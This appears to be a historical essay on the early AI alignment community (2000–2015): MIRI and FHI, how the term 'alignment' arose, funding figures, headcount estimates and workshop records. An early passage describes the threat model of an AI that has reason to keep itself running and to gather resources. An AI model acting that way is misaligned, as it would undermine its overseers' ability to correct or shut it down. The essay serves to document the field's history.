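# The Early AI Alignment Research Community, 2000 to 2015: Size, Working Conditions and Disagreement over Method

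## The people, organisations and terms, 2000 to January 2015

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised the problem in 1960, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the benefits of an "ultraintelligent machine" depended on its makers being able to control it. In 2000 the Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was set up to work on the problem. Over the next fifteen years a loose group of researchers, writers and donors formed around it and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. The period ends with a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, because well-known academics and much larger sums of money came in soon afterwards.

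By 2014, these people expected that someone would eventually build a machine that makes better decisions than humans do in almost every field, and that it would choose its actions by how well they serve some objective. They thought the objective would probably leave things out, because human values are hard to write down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the consequence mathematically in a November 2014 essay that FHI quoted as a description of its own position. If a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. It loses nothing by giving up any amount of them for a slight gain on the ones that count, and some of the neglected variables may be things people care about. Such a system would also have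 reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help with nearly any task. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) split the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct it, since the first version is bound to contain mistakes.

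### From the Singularity Institute to Puerto Rico

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. In this circle, "the Singularity" meant the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. The institute at first intended to build such a machine itself. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms until 2006 gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When the institute gained charitable status in 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would grow into the first AI beyond the human level. In July 2001 the institute began work on a programming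 language for this purpose, called Flare, which it abandoned in 2003.

The institute's ambition to build an AI faded slowly. In May 2007 it changed its mission to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. That September it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it backed his OpenCog project, an attempt at a general AI architecture. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer with money from Google. The 2010 mission statement put more emphasis on theory and on fostering a research community, but the 2013 version still included a clause about implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

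FHI began in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2003 he had published the paper that introduced the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Much of the argument in the following years took place on blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there at length about reasoning and AI. At the end of 2008 he and Hanson debated on the blog whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would far outpace the rest of the world. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to seed LessWrong, a public forum where a good part of the early technical work later appeared.

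LessWrong also helped the Singularity Institute recruit. Many participants in the institute's Visiting Fellows Program, which opened in 2009 and offered several weeks of joint research, had first come across the institute on the forum. The institute's strategic plan of August 2011 listed LessWrong as a resource to cultivate and a place to find supporters. Outsiders also learned about the field there. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose readers kept asking about the institute, drew its background on the subject only from the two blogs and conversation with the institute's president, Michael Vassar.

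The institute also reached people through the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of technology in general, with speakers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It held the first at Stanford on 13 May 2006 and then one a year until October 2012, seven in all, in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. Thousands of people attended over the years, far more than worked on AI alignment, so attendance is a poor guide to the size of the field.

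In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) carried the slogan "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", and its director, Luke Muehlhauser, argued there that the community of supporters had grown large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them. The sale obliged the institute to change its name to avoid confusion with the buyer, and on 30 January 2013 it became MIRI. MIRI (2013) explained in the announcement that researchers it had consulted said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. When the new website opened in February, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a change of focus from "movement-building" to technical research.

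*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) said that the institute, which had been doing research, rationality training and the Summit, would now do only research. The training went to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI also planned to do less public outreach, partly because FHI and a new centre at Cambridge could do it with the prestige of elite universities. Within research, MIRI gave priority to mathematics, partly because it expected mathematicians to take up a precisely stated problem whether or not they shared its concerns.

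The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had received press coverage by November 2012 and launched in July 2013. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed in the spring of 2014. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to bring the arguments to readers outside the community. By the end of the year, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had both publicly warned about advanced AI.

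The new organisations shared people, so their number is not a reliable measure of the community's growth, and adding up their memberships would count some people two or three times. Russell appears as an external adviser in CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), and MIRI often did its strategic research together with FHI. Paul Christiano, a Berkeley researcher who attended MIRI's first workshop, launched the forecasting project AI Impacts with Katja Grace in August 2014, with funding that passed through MIRI.

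The Puerto Rico conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists FLI as the organiser, while the timeline of MIRI's own history lists MIRI as co-organiser. An open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI appeared the same month. Its signatories included Russell, Hawking, Musk and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director later that year, called the conference the "turning point" at which top academics began to focus on AI risk. He had a stake in that view, but the names on the letter support it to some extent, as does the first round of research grants, which FLI announced in July with money from Musk.

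### How the field got its name

For nearly all of this period the group called its subject "Friendly AI", and nobody in it would have called themselves an alignment researcher. Yudkowsky set out the term in *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, and used it to mean the study of how to get beneficial and harmless actions from an AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. The term appeared in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook in December 2009, and MIRI still used it in its strategy for 2013, to mean a stably self-improving AI with humane values.

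Other names were in use by then. Bostrom wrote of "the control problem" in *Superintelligence*, and Christiano still preferred "AI control" in 2016. FLI described the Puerto Rico meeting as a conference on "AI safety", a broader term that can also cover accidents with ordinary systems. Neither "control" nor "safety" implies that a machine must share human values to be safe.

The change to "alignment" took place within a few weeks at the end of 2014. In his November essay Russell called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" and spoke of "the value alignment problem". Drafts of MIRI's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a MIRI staff member's comment in the forum thread *When was the term "AI alignment" coined*. The finished agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, came out on 23 December with MIRI's *Our new technical research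 agenda overview* (2014). It used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

Who coined the term is less clear. The same staff member recalled that Russell had suggested it to MIRI earlier in 2014, but another participant in the thread asked Russell in person and heard that he had not coined it. Both accounts may be right, since Russell could have passed on a phrase he had not invented, and the phrases also differed. Russell wrote of "value alignment", while MIRI preferred "AI alignment" because it did not want readers to think that teaching values to a machine was the whole problem. Russell also applied his term to a wider range of systems. In his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015, he argued that household robots and self-driving cars would need research on value alignment too, long before anything superintelligent existed.

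The name took years to settle. An answer on the LessWrong page *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"* traces it from Russell's essay to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, then to Yudkowsky in 2015 and Christiano in 2016. By that account, it caught on only in 2018, when Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* started in April and the Alignment Forum opened in July. The answer also cites a forerunner, a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter, which had only 18 citations at the time of writing.

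"The early alignment community" is a later name that the people it describes did not use, and the choice of name affects any count of them. A count of everyone who worked on Friendly AI in 2008 might include Goertzel's programmers, who were building a general AI with the institute's support, while a count of people doing what would now be considered alignment research might leave them out. No membership list exists to settle which count is right.

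### Four claims and the records that bear on them

People say that this group was tiny, that much of its work was part-time, that few of its members could run deep-learning experiments, and that it had no agreed method. These claims can all be checked, each against a different kind of evidence.

Accounts and staff lists provide evidence of the community's size. American charities file a yearly return called Form 990, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* covers MIRI's from 2010 onward. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination*, an outsider's reading of the filings from before 2010, found that Peter Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of the institute's revenue. Such filings are good evidence about money but much weaker evidence about people, because they don't include someone who posted a proof on LessWrong unpaid.

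A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the work of one person in a full-time job, and it is a useful unit for measuring part-time work. Two researchers who each spend half their working week on a subject make one FTE, so a field can have many researchers but few FTEs. Workshop records help in estimating FTEs because they often give each participant's employer. A blog post by MIRI (2013) lists the four people at its first research workshop, held over eight days in November 2012. Yudkowsky came from MIRI, Christiano from Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász from Google. Three of the four had their main affiliation outside MIRI, though the list does not show how many hours any of them spent on the subject during the rest of the year.

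Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which are trained by adjusting the strengths of their connections to improve their outputs. It began to win major benchmarks in 2012, so for most of the period there were no powerful deep-learning systems to study. The group was linked to the people who would build them through Shane Legg, who had received a $10,000 prize in the Singularity Institute's name before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Google announced its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Evidence on whether such links gave safety researchers any practical access would have to come from papers of the time, surveys of researchers and later recollections. The recollections need the most care, since people looking back now that large neural networks are common may overestimate how foreseeable this was in 2010.

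The claim about method uses an idea from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field work from a paradigm, an achievement they accept as the model for what to study and what counts as a solution. A preparadigmatic field has no such model yet, so rival schools each start from the foundations and judge one another's results by different standards.

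In MIRI's agenda of December 2014, Soares and Fallenstein held that theory has to come before application where mistakes can be fatal. One reader disagreed at once in the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*. He doubted that a useful theory of safety could exist before advanced machine intelligence did, and thought the two would have to develop together. He had found even a primitive working prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

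## Budgets and headcounts: how small the field was

Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is the main attempt to add up what the early field spent. Farquhar estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and added a loose forecast for 2017.

He counted only organisations that were explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that machines far more capable than people would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A project qualified if it described itself that way or if people in the field pointed him to it. Where an organisation gave only part of its effort to AI, he estimated the share from its mix of projects. He left out near-term AI policy and computer scientists who worked on auditing, transparency or software verification for other reasons.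 He also tried to assign money to the year the work was done. For example, FLI awarded its first grants in 2015, but he assumed the recipients spent nothing until 2016.

The data behind the totals vary in quality. Farquhar sorted the FLI grants by their abstracts and other projects by their websites. For companies, he asked some of their researchers and some outsiders how much time went to safety, then multiplied the answer by roughly $300,000 per researcher. These estimates don't affect the 2014 total, because he put company and university spending that year at zero. The figures for later years are less reliable. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his own breakdown shows a rise of about 60%, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million.

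| Farquhar's estimates, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

According to Farquhar, FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014, in roughly equal parts. FHI mostly studied macrostrategy (which large-scale choices matter most for humanity's long-run future) and did limited technical research. MIRI pursued a fairly focused technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning. If that is right, hardly any of the 2014 budget paid for people to run deep-learning experiments on safety. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area.

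### The tax filings

Farquhar's study gives $1.75 million both as the whole field's spending in 2014 and as MIRI's budget in 2016. MIRI's tax filings show that the match is a coincidence, not a copying error. ProPublica lists MIRI's expenses as $947,787 in 2014 and $1,764,736 in 2016.

MIRI's expenses in its 2014 filing match Farquhar's $0.95 million for technical research at non-profits, which leaves the other $0.80 million of his total for FHI. He therefore counted everything MIRI spent, including rent and legal bills, as technical research. He included nothing for CSER, FLI or the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small strategy group, although all three existed by then. His total is therefore probably a little low, though none of the three was spending much on AI.

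| MIRI's Form 990 | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 |

Expenses are a better guide to activity than revenue. In 2013 MIRI took in more than twice what it spent. The 2014 revenue figure depends heavily on bookkeeping, because that year MIRI moved from cash accounting, which records money when it changes hands, to accrual accounting, which records it when the organisation earns or owes it. In its Form 990 for 2014, MIRI spread the resulting $663,840 adjustment over four years, so it reported $497,880 less revenue there than in its own financial statements. Its expenses were the same in both. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) explains that the previous annual review ran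 from March to February, so that review and the filings cover different periods.

Expenses before 2013 also overstate spending on research, since they include the Singularity Summit. Income from programmes rose from $158,891 in 2010 to $295,086 in 2012, then fell to $1,203 in 2013, after the institute had sold the Summit. In *SIAI*, Brandon Reinhart found that all of this income came from the Summit, which made a surplus in 2010. The Summit therefore cost somewhat less than $158,891 that year, and the institute's other work cost about half a million dollars. Total expenses fell from $1.31 million in 2012 to $0.70 million in 2013 as the institute moved to research alone.

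There is no digitised total for 2009, although MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page has the institute's own copies of its returns back to 2000. Reinhart found that the institute spent less in 2009 than in 2008, even though it held a larger Summit and started the Visiting Fellows Program. The institute also reported the theft of $118,803 that year, more than any of its officers earned. Yudkowsky's 2009 pay appears as $95,000 because the payroll company paid him for January 2010 a month early. In an organisation this small, such an error is enough to distort a year-on-year comparison.

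FHI's half of the 2014 total is harder to check, because FHI was part of Oxford University and filed no return of its own. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a final report by one of FHI's first researchers, lists the institute's income by funder over periods of several years. The Oxford Martin School, which funds research across the university's departments, gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and a further £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for work on future technologies. The insurer Amlin gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for a project on risk models in insurance, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016.

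The £1.2 million grant can be used as a rough check on Farquhar's figure of $0.80 million. If FHI spread the grant over three years, it comes to £0.4 million a year, and over two years, £0.6 million. At about $1.65 to the pound, that is between $0.66 million and $0.99 million a year, so Farquhar's figure is plausible. It may overstate spending on AI risk, however, because the same programme also produced a well-known study of how many jobs computers might take over.

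FHI's share should not be applied to its early years, because most of its budget before about 2011 does not belong in a count of alignment work. Sandberg recalls that in those years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay its bills. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, its agenda at first dealt mainly with the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major focus only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

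### From dollars to researchers

A budget limits how many people a field can pay. Suppose a field spends B dollars in a year, a fraction *a* of that goes on administration, and each researcher costs *c* dollars in pay, taxes and benefits. The largest number of full-time researchers it can support is then

N = B × (1 − a) / c

Low values of *a* and *c* give a ceiling on the number of researchers. Salaries at the Singularity Institute were low. Its four full-time employees earned about $36,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $80,000 a year, an average of $56,500, according to GiveWell's interview with the institute (GiveWell, 2011). With *c* at $60,000 and *a* at 25%, the ceiling for 2014 is 1,750,000 × 0.75 / 60,000, or about 22 full-time researchers in the whole field.

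The real number was almost certainly lower. MIRI's Form 990 for 2014 lists $418,511, or 44% of its spending, under programmes. It lists $480,755 under management, including $107,971 in legal fees, and $48,521 under fundraising. MIRI had eight employees that year, including administrators, and their pay and benefits averaged about $62,000. If the whole field had the same cost per person and spent the same 56% outside its programmes, the ceiling falls to about 12. Some of MIRI's programme spending also went to outreach, such as a popular book, which would lower the ceiling further.

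MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million in 2016 and, by Farquhar's count, seven research fellows at the end of that year. That is about $250,000 per fellow, including the organisation's other costs. At that rate, the whole field's spending in 2014 would have supported seven researchers.

The field still looks small if the assumptions are pushed to the other extreme. With no spending on administration and every researcher earning $36,000, the lowest salary GiveWell recorded, the money would have paid for 48 people. The same method gives far fewer for 2010. Subtracting the Summit's income from the institute's expenses leaves about $486,000, enough for six researchers at $60,000 each if a quarter of it went to administration.

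These ceilings apply only to people whom the field paid a normal salary. They leave out volunteers, students, people who worked on the subject while paid by Google or a university, and people who lived on very little. According to GiveWell, the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month in total, and some fellows received only room and board. A few dozen more people could have contributed in these ways without leaving much trace in the accounts.

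Volunteers could not have made up for a lack of computers so easily. MIRI spent $10,912 on information technology in 2014, and the office equipment on its books had originally cost $6,760. It was not buying the computers it would have needed to do much deep learning.

### Headcounts projected backwards

There are few funding figures from before 2010, so people who want a longer history tend to start with today's organisations and work backwards. A 2025 estimate posted on a public forum did this with 70 technical safety organisations. Its author found each one's founding year, estimated its present staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), and assumed that it had employed that many people since it opened. DeepMind was listed with 30 safety researchers and a founding year of 2010, so it added 30 FTEs to every year from 2010 onward. The model's total for 2015 was about 50 FTEs.

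Someone who had been around the field in 2015 objected that at most 30 people were doing such work then. The author agreed that the estimate of 50 was too high and attributed the error to assuming that each organisation's staff stayed constant, giving DeepMind as the example. The author suggested that a better model might start each organisation with one full-time equivalent and let it grow steadily.

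For DeepMind, that means going from 1 FTE in 2010 to 30 in 2025. Five of those fifteen years had passed by 2015, so the 2015 estimate is 1 + 29 × 5/15, or about 11. Correcting this one organisation lowers the total by 19 FTEs, to about 31, which is close to what the objector remembered.

Even an estimate of 11 is too high. Farquhar put DeepMind's technical safety group at three or four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, based on informal reports of hiring, and said that most of them had only just arrived. Assuming steady growth from the company's founding in 2010 would give nearly 13 by then. DeepMind existed for years before it had a safety team of any size, so its founding date is a poor guide to when the work began. The same problem affects estimates for any large company or university group that took up safety late.

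Estimates for past years can also change between editions with the choice of model. The same author's earlier version, from 2022, let each organisation grow in a straight line from zero, dated DeepMind to 2012 and gave it 20 researchers. That method puts six researchers at DeepMind in 2015, while the later one puts 30 there. A reader noticed that the estimate for the whole technical field in 2016 had risen from under 50 in the first version to over 100 in the second. The author replied that the new list included more organisations, and again pointed to the constant-staff assumption. The later version may also undercount the field. Of its 70 organisations, 67 were still active in 2025, which suggests that the list misses groups that closed early on.

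### Whom to count

Counts of people currently in the field avoid these problems but can still differ by a factor of eight. Around 2020, one count put 34 people at FHI, 40 at MIRI and 41 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell set up at Berkeley in 2016. About two years later, a critic checked these figures against the organisations' staff. He counted four people in FHI's AI safety research group, nine on MIRI's research staff page and 24 on the whole staff of the Berkeley centre, including assistants and visiting fellows.

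The person who made the count agreed with his critic about most of the facts but disagreed about who was a researcher. At FHI he had included members of a training programme for young researchers, which he had expected to grow, and at Berkeley he had included PhD students. For MIRI he had relied on well-connected people who told him that the public page left many out. He had also counted people in strategy and policy, whereas the critic wanted only those doing technical alignment research.

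He later guessed that 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project, and that their work came to 350 FTEs. The second number is lower only because some of them worked part-time. Even a single institute's staff size is uncertain. The critic counted 59 people at FHI, while Sandberg remembers a peak of around 40, plus a changing group of interns, fellows and visitors.

Choices like these matter more for 2014, because the upper estimate for the entire field is only 22 people, and including or excluding four of them changes the count by almost a fifth. Sandberg reports that FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, one in 2011 and one in 2012. A strict count of technical researchers at FHI might include only those two and leave out Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. Farquhar's breakdown must have counted FHI's technical staff under strategy, because MIRI's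 spending accounts for the whole technical line.

### The rest of AI research

The disagreements are small compared with the size of AI research as a whole. In January 2014, MIRI published an estimate of that size, written with Jonah Sinick, as a first attempt for others to improve on. By most of the measures they tried, AI made up about 10% of computer science. For example, it had 106 of the 1,360 journals in Microsoft's academic index and 6 of the 46 Turing Awards, the top prize in computing. One professional society for the subject, the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, had about 7,000 members, or roughly 320 for every alignment researcher, using the upper estimate of 22.

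MIRI also looked at public funding. The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science, gave its division for intelligent systems $169 million in 2011. MIRI assumed that the division's three programmes received equal shares, which would give the one closest to AI about $56 million. Farquhar's total for 2014 is about 3% of that $56 million, and the comparison leaves out military agencies, companies and all other countries.

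Safety research has grown greatly since then. The 2025 estimate that was wrong about 2015 is more reliable for 2025, because its author used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications. The estimated total is about 1,100 FTEs, fifty times the upper bound for 2014, with about 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. The estimate has errors, but correcting them would not bring the total near the 2014 level. The list included one organisation twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and it gave 30 for DeepMind's safety team, which a reader put at over 40. Another reader suspected that the total was too low by a third or more, because the author's estimates for past years kept going up.

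The early field may look small only because Farquhar left so much out. He excluded machine ethics, which tried to build moral rules or reasoning into machines. He also excluded formal verification, an established part of computer science that proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, and safety engineering, which had long worked on preventing deaths when aircraft and power stations fail. All of this work could be relevant to advanced AI, and Farquhar accepted that some of it might be. He left it out partly because its relevance and budgets were much harder to assess.

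The field also overlapped with other research. Two of the 2009 papers by Singularity Institute fellows that Reinhart lists in *SIAI* have "machine ethics" in their titles. Farquhar's figure for universities in 2014 is zero, even though Russell, a professor at Berkeley, was writing about value alignment that year. For 2016 the figure is $1.22 million, mostly from FLI's grants. Some of the recipients had probably been doing similar work before anyone funded it as AI safety, so part of the growth after 2014 may be existing work under a new label.

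If relevant work elsewhere was worth nine times what FHI and MIRI spent, the 2014 total would rise to $17.5 million and the ceiling to about 220 researchers. That sum would still be less than a third of one American funding programme, but a field of 220 people would not be tiny, so excluding the other work affects how small the field appears.

Whether these people belong in the count depends on what they were trying to do. Someone verifying software in 2014 normally started from a specification and proved that the program met it, but for Russell and MIRI, finding the right specification was much of the problem. A verification researcher's work might well have helped with that later, even if the researcher wasn't working on it in 2014. The figure of 22 or fewer is a fair upper limit on the number of full-time researchers the field paid to work directly on the problem, but a poor measure of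 all the research that might turn out to be useful for it.

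## Staff lists and workshop records: who did the work and in how much of their time

The field's 2014 budget could have paid for at most 22 full-time researchers, but the staff lists show far fewer. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser counted the other four, including himself, as operations staff. He thought the ratio was right for the time, because people who can raise money and organise events are easier to find than people who can do the research, and he wanted researchers to spend almost none of their time on such tasks.

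A staff list covers only one date. Alex Altair was a MIRI researcher when he published a paper on decision theory in April 2013, but he was not on the full-time staff in December. Carl Shulman, whom MIRI had paid for years, mostly for work on strategy, is also missing from the December list, so he had either left by then or worked on other terms.

Job titles can also mislead. In March 2014 MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) announced four new researchers. According to Muehlhauser (2014), in *One Medical expansion of MIRI*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein were joining full-time to work on Friendly AI theory, while Rob Bensinger, who wrote explanations of open problems, and Katja Grace, who worked on forecasting, were part-time. If the two part-timers each worked half the week, which MIRI did not state, the four hires came to three full-time equivalents. At a party that month, Muehlhauser told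 supporters that they could mark March 2014 as the date when MIRI, by then more than thirteen years old, started building its Friendly AI team.

The table covers the main contributors from 2012 to 2014. "Unknown" marks details that cannot be determined from MIRI's reviews, announcements and workshop records, though the person's university or employer might be able to supply them.

| Person | Work | Main employer or occupation | Pay for this work | Share of time |
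|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Theory, strategy | MIRI | Paid | Full-time |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Strategy | MIRI | Paid | Full-time, but mainly as executive director |
| Carl Shulman | Strategy | MIRI, for at least part of the period | Paid | Unknown |
| Nate Soares | Theory | MIRI from 2014; unknown before | Paid from 2014 | Full-time from 2014 |
| Benja Fallenstein | Theory | MIRI from 2014; unknown before | Paid from 2014 | Full-time from 2014 |
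| Rob Bensinger | Explaining open problems | Unknown | Paid by MIRI | Part-time |
| Katja Grace | Forecasting | Unknown | Paid by MIRI from 2014 | Part-time |
| Nick Bostrom | Strategy | FHI (director) | Paid | Unknown |
| Stuart Armstrong | Strategy, decision theory | FHI | Probably paid | Unknown |
| Anders Sandberg | Strategy | FHI | Probably paid | Unknown |
| Daniel Dewey | Value learning | FHI; also a MIRI research associate | Probably paid | Unknown |
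| Paul Christiano | Theory | Doctoral student at Berkeley; also a MIRI research associate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wei Dai | Decision theory | Computer engineer | Unpaid | Unknown |
| Gary Drescher | Decision theory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vladimir Slepnev | Decision theory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Safety engineering, surveys | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bill Hibbard | Design of AI goals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
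| Steve Omohundro | AI motivation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only four of these eighteen people definitely had full-time posts at MIRI, and two of the four started in 2014. The FHI researchers are harder to classify because the institute studied many subjects, so someone with a full-time post there could have spent only part of their time on AI. MIRI's interview with Sandberg in early 2014, for example, was about space colonisation.

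MIRI depended on people outside its full-time staff. According to its review of its 2013 strategy work, it published four strategy papers directly that year. Yudkowsky wrote one. The other three were by Grace, by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy, and by Fallenstein and a co-author, none of whom were on the full-time staff at the end of the year. These lists are not enough to work out what fraction of research across the whole field was part-time.

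### Fellows, interns and associates

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002, a year and a half before it announced an executive director. In early 2009 the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), advertised on LessWrong for skilled volunteers and interns before it had decided what they would do. The forum had a temporary ban on discussing AI, but the post was exempt because it was urgent.

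In the summer of 2009, fifteen people gathered in a big house in Santa Clara, and in December the Singularity Institute began taking visiting fellows all year round. Fellows got room, board and, if they needed it, airfare, but no stipend, according to *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) by Anna Salamon, who handled the applications. Her advertisement for the following summer, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), offered stays of one week to three months.

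One of the 2009 fellows, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of his holiday there. He worked on the website for the Singularity Summit, on an online forecasting tool called The Uncertain Future, and on papers with Shulman and Nick Tarleton. Only some of this was alignment research, so counting the fifteen fellows as fifteen researchers would be wrong. The terms also affected who could come. One reader of Salamon's call wrote that taking a month off work without a salary would be difficult, which would have been less of a problem for students.

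Interns could rise quickly. Amy Willey Labenz started as an intern in September 2009, uncovered that year's theft from the institute two months later, and was chief compliance officer by the end of the year. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November.

Research associates contributed to MIRI's research without joining its full-time staff. Christiano, Dewey and Joshua Fox, who wrote a paper on safety engineering with Yampolskiy, all held the title at some point. MIRI's reviews for 2013 do not give their hours or mention any pay, but their work made up a good part of the institute's output. When Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's publications on Friendly AI from 2000 to 2012, he considered only three papers even somewhat technical. Two were by Peter de Blanc, a former MIRI researcher, and the third was Dewey's 2011 paper on value learning.

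Christiano had an even larger role, as he was in charge of one of MIRI's main lines of research while still a doctoral student. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting in which Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who at MIRI was doing what. Yudkowsky's next job was to describe open problems as fast as he could, while Muehlhauser and two colleagues ran the administration and organised workshops. Christiano was developing the result of the first workshop further. He had just given a talk on it at Harvard and was writing it up for a journal.

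### The workshops

Workshops became MIRI's main way of working with people who had other jobs. MIRI held the first as an experiment in Berkeley from 11 to 18 November 2012. The four participants produced the core of a paper on how a formal system can assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. This persuaded MIRI to hold five more in 2013 to find researchers to hire, introduce others to the open problems, and make progress on them.

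| Workshop | Participants | Length | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 8 days | Core result of the paper on probability and truth |
| April 2013 | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | 3 weeks | Progress on three problems, including cooperation between programs |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | A result that Abram Demski described in a blog post |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | New test problems in decision theory and some progress on formalising it |
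| November 2013, in Oxford | 11 | 1 week | Theoretical progress that the December workshop built on |
| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | Seven technical reports |

The 2013 workshops had 35 participants, and another seven people came only for a first day. Attendance across the five workshops adds up to 55, so the average participant went to one or two. If everyone at the four one-week workshops stayed the whole week, those workshops took 43 person-weeks. The April workshop adds at least 15, for the five people who stayed all three weeks, and at most 36. The total is therefore between 58 and 79 person-weeks, or between 1.2 and 1.6 FTEs at 48 working weeks a year. Some of those weeks were Yudkowsky's, which MIRI was already paying for.

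Each workshop spent its first day or two on tutorials rather than research, which could take up more than a quarter of a one-week meeting. MIRI planned a workshop for May 2014 that was only for people who had attended one before, so that it could spend less time teaching background material.

Most participants were early in their careers. Muehlhauser wrote that nearly all were under 30 and that relatively few had published much. Fifteen had a doctorate, and three were assistant professors or more senior academics. He concluded that MIRI needed more experienced people, who would know more of the related results and have more practice at writing for peer review.

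Nine of the fifteen doctorates were in mathematics and only four in computer science. This suited MIRI's plans, but Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who was at the meeting with Karnofsky, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

The workshops were most successful as a way to recruit. MIRI opened applications in June 2013 and received 227 serious ones by the end of the year. It had judged 60 of them promising and still had 47 to process. Of the promising applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year, and about half of those had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

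Two workshop participants, Fallenstein and Soares, became full-time researchers in 2014. Fallenstein had attended four workshops by then, according to MIRI. Soares had attended only the December workshop, after quickly improving his mathematics with textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses.

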